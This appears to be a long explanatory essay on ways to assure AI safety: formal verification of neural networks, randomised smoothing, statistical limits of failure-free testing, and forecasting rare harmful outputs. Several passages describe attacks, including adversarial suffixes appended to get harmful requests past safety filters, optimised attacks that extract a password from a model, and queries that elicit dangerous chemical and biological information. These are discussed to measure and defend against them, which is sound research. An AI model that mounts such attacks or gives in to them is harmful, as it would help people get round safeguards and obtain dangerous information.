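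Linear bound propagation keeps more information because it bounds each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the x terms cancel and leave h₃ ≤ 1, so y is at most 2 and the specification holds.

### Splitting into cases

A complete solver, which can always prove or disprove a property given enough time, splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In the example, it can handle x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In the first case, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so interval bounds alone give y ≤ 2. The second case is the same with h₁ and h₂ swapped, and since the two cases cover every input, y ≤ 2 always holds.

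The input to h₃ is never negative, so that unit stays on throughout the region and the solver does not need to split on it. Only units that can be either on or off within the region need splitting. The problem is NP-complete, and with k such units there may be 2^k cases. Modern solvers use branch and bound. They split on one unit, compute new bounds for both halves, discard any half that the bounds prove safe, and split the rest again. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the solver can find the exact maximum for that case.

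Agarwal tested interval bounds alone on a network with two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output. The output had to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal ran the method on nested boxes inside that region. It certified those covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

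This is weak evidence for the trilemma, though Agarwal presents it as empirical confirmation. The network was right on only 95% of the points in a test grid, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere in the region, in which case a sound verifier could not have certified it. If the output never falls below 0.5, the verifier failed because its interval bounds were loose, since an exact check of this network would be easy. Each of the 32 hidden units switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and these lines divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. A solver could check all of them almost instantly, but Agarwal reports no such check.

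### What solvers attempt in competition

Researchers compare solvers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give results for seven solvers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers set 25 groups of problems, each problem with a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the specification in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

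| Network | Parameters | What the solver had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around variants of a sentence gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimated remaining life is stable, moves in the right direction and stays within a range |
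| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | The generated vehicle appears at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

VGG-16, the largest network entered, was in the second track, so the winner's totals above do not include it. Its size alone does not show that any tool proved much about it.

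The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The largest image generators have 68 million parameters, but they take only five input numbers, each confined to a small range. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller, but transformers are so hard to verify that the team that proposed these models had to cut them to two or three layers and replace a standard component. The simplified models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Language models have billions of parameters.

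The regions of input that a proof covers are often tiny. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object after its camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4,000 of a degree. The proof covers infinitely many camera positions, but it no longer applies once the robot rolls a few centimetres. Other problems do cover every possible case. One group requires safety conditions to hold throughout a controller's entire bounded state space, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

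Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound. NeuralSAT had five and CORA two. Some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another, because computers round numbers differently. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, the counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA. A certificate that ignores rounding therefore covers an idealised network and may not cover the one in use. The organisers want solvers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

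### Randomised smoothing

Solvers struggle with large networks because they have to track the network's internal computations. Randomised smoothing uses only the outputs, so it works on a classifier of any size. It builds a new classifier around the old one that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the old classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change if an attacker alters the image by less than a distance

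R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve. A noisy copy gets the most common label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.977 becomes about 2. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

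The proof works because moving an image by a distance r moves its cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a label very common in one must remain common in the other. In the worst case, the classifier switches labels at a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The top label's probability then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises by the same number of standard deviations, and the two probabilities are equal when r reaches R.

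With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over 150,528 pixel values could alter each by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. A change confined to a few pixels could alter each of them much more.

Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 1.9. The proof guarantees that no attack within the radius can succeed if the estimate of p₁ is right, but there is up to a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so users have to run the model many times per image and accept any loss of accuracy from the noise. Cohen,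 Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct labels within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

### Certificates for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, so certificates for language models usually cover only certain edits an attacker might make. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for attacks that append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter.

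Their method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a set limit. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses the prompt. With a limit of 20, the filter checks 21 versions, and if an attacker has appended up to 20 tokens to a request, one of those versions is the original request. So if the filter flags that request on its own, the system will refuse it with any such suffix. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, and the guarantee covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter per prompt.

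When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts in their tests, so the guarantee applied to those. It does not cover the prompts the filter missed, untested harmful requests, or attacks that reword the request.

The proof for the sentence classifier at VNN-COMP covers only part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for the competition. A small network then uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for example by whether it asks if the user is talking to a robot. For each such question, researchers generated misspelled and reworded versions and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The solver has to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the larger model that produces the numbers, so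 a new rewording may produce a list outside the box.

Both certificates concern a component that screens what users write. Neither covers what a language model writes back.

### The specification gap

The rules for the collision-avoidance network specify which advice it should give when another aircraft has a certain position and speed. A proof that the network follows these rules does not show that the two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on the sensors, the pilot and what the other aircraft does. To prove that they stay apart, someone would have to describe all of these mathematically and then show by measurement that the description is accurate.

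For a chatbot, even the first step of a proof, stating the property to be proved, is hard. As Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". TLA+ is a language for specifying how software should behave over time. It describes a run of a system as a sequence of states and has operators such as "always" and "eventually", which suit rules like "at most one traffic light is green at any time". Nobody has a comparable formula for "this reply harms no one". The same instructions for mixing cleaning products might protect one reader and help another hurt somebody. A definition of harm would have to cover what readers do next, so the proof would also need a model of the readers.

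Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, see this shift in ordinary software too. In *The proof is in the spec*, they argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to close the gap by modelling both the AI and the world around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out this approach. The approach requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

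The first argument for the programme is that tests are weak evidence of safety when a single failure could be catastrophic. Engineers already rely on mathematical models for bridges, with safety margins to allow for what the models leave out. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding it and does not require trust in whoever found it, so an AI could write its own proofs. Verification might not require understanding how the AI works, because a verifier could check each action the AI proposes instead. For a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof that the risk of harm from a requested sequence stays below a cautious limit.

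Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered errors in the code, but not the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only around 20% of the risk.

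He also doubts that anyone can build the world models. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The data are missing too. A map of one millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes.

One reply is that Dickson chose an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. To check that a machine won't make smallpox, it is enough to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a proof can show that the machine never skips the comparison. Nobody has to simulate a body. Supporters of the approach have proposed other narrow guarantees, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. A model also doesn't have to be exact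 if its errors are all on the safe side. For example, an engineer can assume that every lorry on a bridge is fully loaded instead of weighing them.

This reply is convincing for those narrow aims, but accepting it means giving up much of the original ambition. A proof about a list does not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and biologists have to decide what belongs there. Safe-side assumptions help only when people know which direction is safe. More weight is always worse for a bridge, but a chatbot's developer has no such rule for judging which answers are worse for the people who read them.

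Dickson's other objection is that a buyer can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to check which model is answering. Proofs about compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs, partly solve this problem because a customer can compare the installed file with the verified one. These proofs don't help with manufacturing defects or with a remote server that the customer can't inspect.

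Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with modelling and specification. The evidence from 2026 so far fits that prediction.

### What AI has made cheap

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work. Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). A program checks every line, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

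The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude replaced that sampling with proof for 239 of the project's small test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

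There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, far more than the chatbot's 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A huge input space therefore doesn't prevent a proof if the program has the right structure. Programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code is safe, such as a line that checks the length of a list before reading from it. That reason applies to every input, and a proof can state it explicitly.

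The specification was also easy to obtain. "Does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Another project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, translated the 1,276 statements of a logic textbook into a different proof language. The original statements served as the specification, since a translation is correct if it matches the original. AI models completed all but six, which people did by hand in about two days. Theorem estimates that people working without AI would have needed more than two and a half years.

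People still have to help specify more ambitious properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI to verify the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The proofs cover properties such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which readers have to trust or check. These are 1/250 the length of the proofs, but an error in them could make a proof worthless. Cryptographers also needed decades to find precise definitions of secrecy.

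"Formally verified" can therefore mean very different things. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method, but he points out that verified systems can still have bugs and says the label alone gives him little confidence.

None of these projects proves how a large learned model behaves. Suppose Claude proved that the software running the customer-service chatbot never crashes. Most of that software multiplies inputs by the model's weights, so the same proof could still hold if somebody replaced the weights with others of the same size, trained to reveal customers' data. To rule out leaks by the model itself, the developer would need a precise definition of a leak and a proof that accounts for billions of weights. Training provides no equivalent of a programmer's reason for believing that the code is safe.

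The developer can still put proven code around the model. For example, a proof can show that the short program that fetches records from the database fetches only the logged-in customer's records. If the model never saw customer records in training and keeps nothing from other conversations, it has no other customer's data to reveal. This holds for all 10^5000 prompts and doesn't require a theory of how the model works. However, it doesn't stop the chatbot from wrongly telling the customer that a purchase qualifies for a refund.

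## What a run of tests without failures shows

Nobody can yet prove that the customer-service chatbot's refund advice is right, so the developer has to test it. Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 randomly chosen customer questions without a mistake. Its failure rate is then probably low, and a short calculation shows how low.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the chatbot gets a randomly drawn question wrong. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

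(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and regulators expect them to, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the rate of strokes could still be as high as 1 in 500.

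A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. If it answers a billion questions a day, up to 300,000 of those answers could be wrong.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
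| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The chatbot might never fail, and the tests would give the same results, so the limit is not an estimate of its failure rate. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% for the same limit takes about 50% more tests. Setting a limit far below 1/n requires methods that use more information than whether each test passed.

A run of tests without failures is stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones. Kaur calculates the odds of such a run for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Kaur concludes that critics are right to call safety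 benchmarks worthless for rare failures, but not for common ones.

### A million years of testing

Engineers ran into this problem with civil airliners, whose critical equipment was usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

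In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for failure rates of 10^-7 to 10^-9. Their main example is a system that fails on one in a billion 10-hour flights, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure would also give only a rough idea of the rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

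Some engineers hoped to save time by using a statistical model to project how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the last bugs would so rarely cause a failure.

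They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has to handle an enormous number correctly on every flight. A system that receives one input a month has far fewer chances to fail. If engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can check such a system against the same requirement in 16 days.

A chatbot is closer to the exception, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. At ten seconds per answer, 1,000 copies would get through 3 million test questions in a little over eight hours, and 3 billion in almost a year. Somebody or something also has to judge the answers, and a person who spent one minute on each of the 3 million would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

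### How long past success predicts future success

The probability that a system will keep working, which the rule of three does not give, depends partly on what people had reason to believe before the tests. Bayesian statistics can take this into account. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after seeing the results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this approach for software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They described the prior by two numbers, a and b, and found that the probability of a further t hours without failure is

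((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the software, this becomes

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000 without one. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion such hours. To be 99% sure that a future period will be free of failures, the observer would need to have seen a failure-free run 99 times as long as that period.

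The same reasoning works for questions instead of hours. After 10,000 right answers in a row, the chatbot has about an even chance of getting the next 10,000 right. Its chance of getting through a day of a billion questions without a mistake is about 1 in 100,000.

An observer with good reasons to trust the software can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but want even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure. They essentially have to believe it has those odds before they start testing.

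Apart from testing, a development method's good record supports such a belief less than people might expect. If the method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can cover for another, also helps less than it seems to, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

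Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could confirm such extreme reliability before a complex system had been used extensively. They preferred designs that do not need that level of reliability. For example, British guidance for nuclear power told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also have separate safety mechanisms.

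### What changed in twenty years

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reaffirmed the argument. Requirements had since become stricter. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a protection system that failed on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, while the proposed design for a newer reactor called for no more than 1 in a billion.

Once computers had become much faster and cheaper, engineers could run very long tests in simulation. Doubts then shifted to questions such as whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted. The same has happened with chatbots, where producing 3 million answers is easier than showing that the test is realistic and the answers are judged correctly.

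They also corrected a common misreading of their work. Other authors had cited it as setting a fixed limit, often that tests could never support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Their work set no fixed limit, since the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing people can pay for.

They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on confidence. A claim such as "this system fails less than once in a million uses" may be false, so an assessor should attach a probability to it. They also separated two kinds of evidence. Careful design and proofs make it more likely that a program has no faults at all, while tests show how often it fails if it has some.

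### Starting from beliefs that an assessor can defend

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a safety system that must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. The developers aimed for 1 in 100,000, and before testing the assessor is 75% confident that they succeeded. The worst prior that fits this belief puts a probability of 75% on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, and the other 25% on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. Any worse system would be more likely to fail a test and give itself away. After n clean tests,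 the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

0.75 (1 − 10^-5)^n / [0.75 (1 − 10^-5)^n + 0.25 (1 − 10^-4)^n].

This comes to 88% after 10,000 tests without a failure and 99.6% after 50,000. Confidence grows because a system that only just misses the requirement would probably have failed by then.

The starting belief matters a great deal. If the assessor had been only 1% confident that the developers met their goal, 50,000 clean tests would bring the figure to 48%. With no such confidence, the figure would stay at zero however long the tests went on, because they could not rule out that the system falls just short of the requirement.

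An assessor who makes more cautious assumptions can need many more failure-free tests to reach the same confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many such tests would justify 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602. In one of their examples, an assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the prior that the assessor may have had no evidence for.

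### When tests pass or fail together

All the calculations so far assume that the tests are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another. Test prompts often violate this assumption because testers write a few templates and generate many variations of each, and a model that handles one variation will usually handle others from the same template.

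A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 10,000 prompts then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a run without failures more likely.

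One answer per prompt is too few to test a model that chooses its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the language model Llama 3.1 8B led to a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that more answers add little after 20 to 50 per prompt. Repeating a prompt also doesn't test how the model responds to other prompts. A developer who collects 20 answers to each of 500 prompts has 10,000 results, but if the answers to each prompt always agree, they are worth only 500 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 6 in 1,000, which is 20 times higher than it would be for 10,000 independent tests.

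Kaur counts a hundred attacks by a human expert as a single trial if each attack builds on the last. That trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such experts break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. An expert is then nine times as likely to fail to break an acceptable model as an unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence that a model fails on 1 in 2,000 prompts rather than 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure. To measure the 90% figure in practice, testers would have to have the experts attack a model already known to be unsafe.

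Often nobody knows how strongly test results depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this uncertainty in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If these are equal, the tests are independent. At the other extreme, a failure is always followed by another, so the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten or ten million.

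With even a slight suspicion of this kind, more clean tests can lower the guaranteed confidence. If the assessor who was 75% confident that the developers had met their goal also has a 5% suspicion that test results are correlated, the guaranteed confidence peaks at about 90% after some 35,000 clean tests. It then falls to 67% after 200,000 and 9% after 500,000.

More tests without a failure can lead to less confidence in a system, although this seems absurd. A system that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000 independent tests, and has less than a 1% chance of not failing once. A perfect record is therefore suspicious, and the better explanation, among those the assessor has allowed for, is that something makes all the tests pass together.

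Doubt about whether tests are independent can affect ordinary upper limits just as much. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without failures give a 99% upper limit on the failure rate of 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to 1 in 10.

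These worst-case results show the least confidence that the stated beliefs can justify, and an assessor with more evidence can justify more. If the 75% belief is that the system has no faults, a perfect record is no longer suspicious, and confidence rises towards 94% and stays there. That belief may be reasonable for a simple nuclear protection system. Salako and Zhao reject it for self-driving cars because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. A few failures scattered among the successes can help, since they show that the tests do not all pass or fail together, but the assessor then needs many more successes to make up for them.

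### Three assumptions behind every limit

A system can pass a long run of tests without failures because the questions are easy or the judge overlooks mistakes. Any upper bound on the failure rate in use that is inferred from such a run assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, that the judge recognises failures, and that the system does not change after the test.

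Suppose all 10,000 test questions are in English, while 2% of customers write in Welsh and get a wrong answer half the time. The failure rate in use is at least 1%, more than 30 times the limit the developer calculated. Passing more English questions would only move the calculated limit further below the real rate. Making test inputs match real use is a separate problem, and without an argument that they match, a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

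The tested system also has to be the one that customers get. Developers update chatbots often, and a change that fixes one mistake can introduce others. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Starting the count again after each fix discards the evidence of the earlier failure. In 1997, Bev Littlewood and David Wright proposed a more cautious rule, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix made no difference. Salako and Muhammad report that, for the claim about the next 46 demands, an assessor who needed 4,602 tests without a failure would need 9,229 in total if one of them failed.

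Starting again also gives bad systems more opportunities to pass by chance. A version with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If a developer tries 20 versions with this failure rate, each on a fresh set of questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, a test reveals a failure with probability p/2 instead of p. The calculation becomes

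(1 − p/2)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 6/n. The developer's 10,000 clean tests now allow 6 failures in 10,000, or up to 600,000 a day at a billion uses. To get back to the original limit, the developer needs 20,000 clean tests.

A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good answers, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 3 million tests, and people have to check each one before anyone can report that the run had no failures.

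Doubling the number of tests makes up for missed failures only if the judge misses them at random. A judge program that searches for text copied from customer records will miss every paraphrased leak. If half of all leaks are paraphrased, it will miss that same half however many tests are run. The 10,000 clean tests put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of copied leaks, but no bound on the rate of paraphrased ones.

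## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A passed test doesn't show whether the model had a one in a thousand chance of failing or one in a billion. This is why 10,000 tests without a failure only lower the upper limit on its failure rate to 3 in 10,000. To estimate a much lower rate from a similar number of tests, researchers need more information from each test. They can measure how likely the model was to fail on each question, alter the model so that it fails more often and correct for the change, or split one very rare event into several less rare ones.

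A failure can be rare because the chatbot seldom makes the error or because customers seldom ask the question that triggers it. Suppose one in a million of the chatbot's answers is wrong. It may have the same chance of error on every question, because its output is partly random. Or it may always get one unusual question wrong, which only one customer in a million asks. Repeating an ordinary question millions of times would expose the random errors but never the failure on the unusual question.

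### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts rare failures from queries that come close to causing one. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's reply shows a given behaviour, such as revealing dangerous information. If 3 out of 1,000 replies to a query do so, its elicitation probability is about 0.003. A single test of that query would almost certainly pass, but the query is about 1,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour as one with an elicitation probability of 0.000003.

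In a test set of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability shows roughly how risky the worst query in 1,000 is. The developer wants to know about the worst in 100,000 or in a billion. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that the highest values often follow a straight line on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score

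ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above Q is 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since ln(1/n) equals −ln n, this rearranges to

Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues mistakenly print a minus sign before b in this last equation. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

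Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, but this example uses only two. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.001. The two scores are −2.22 and −1.93, which gives a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For n = 100,000, Q is −1.36, which converts to a probability of about 0.02. With the wrong sign on b, the result would be 0.99.

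The probability rises from 10^-4 for the top 1 in 100 to 10^-3 for the top 1 in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size. On a straight line, each further factor of ten in n shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. It becomes −2.25 for the top 1 in 10,000 and −1.69 for the top 1 in 100,000, where the probability is about 0.02.

A service can also be risky when each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, using the fitted line to estimate the unseen part of the distribution.

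The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

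The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the straight-line method tends to overestimate risk because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,000 score. On average, that score is rarer than its rank suggests, so the fitted line climbs too steeply.

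Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. Harmful information can be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

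None of the forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

Forecasting was harder with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that were marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

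The forecast can be far too low when real use includes a rare, riskier kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case from attempts to make a model reveal a password. About 3 in 1,000 were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 attempts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 attempts standing in for real use usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the fitted line described only the ordinary attempts, and a better fitting method could not have supplied the missing information.

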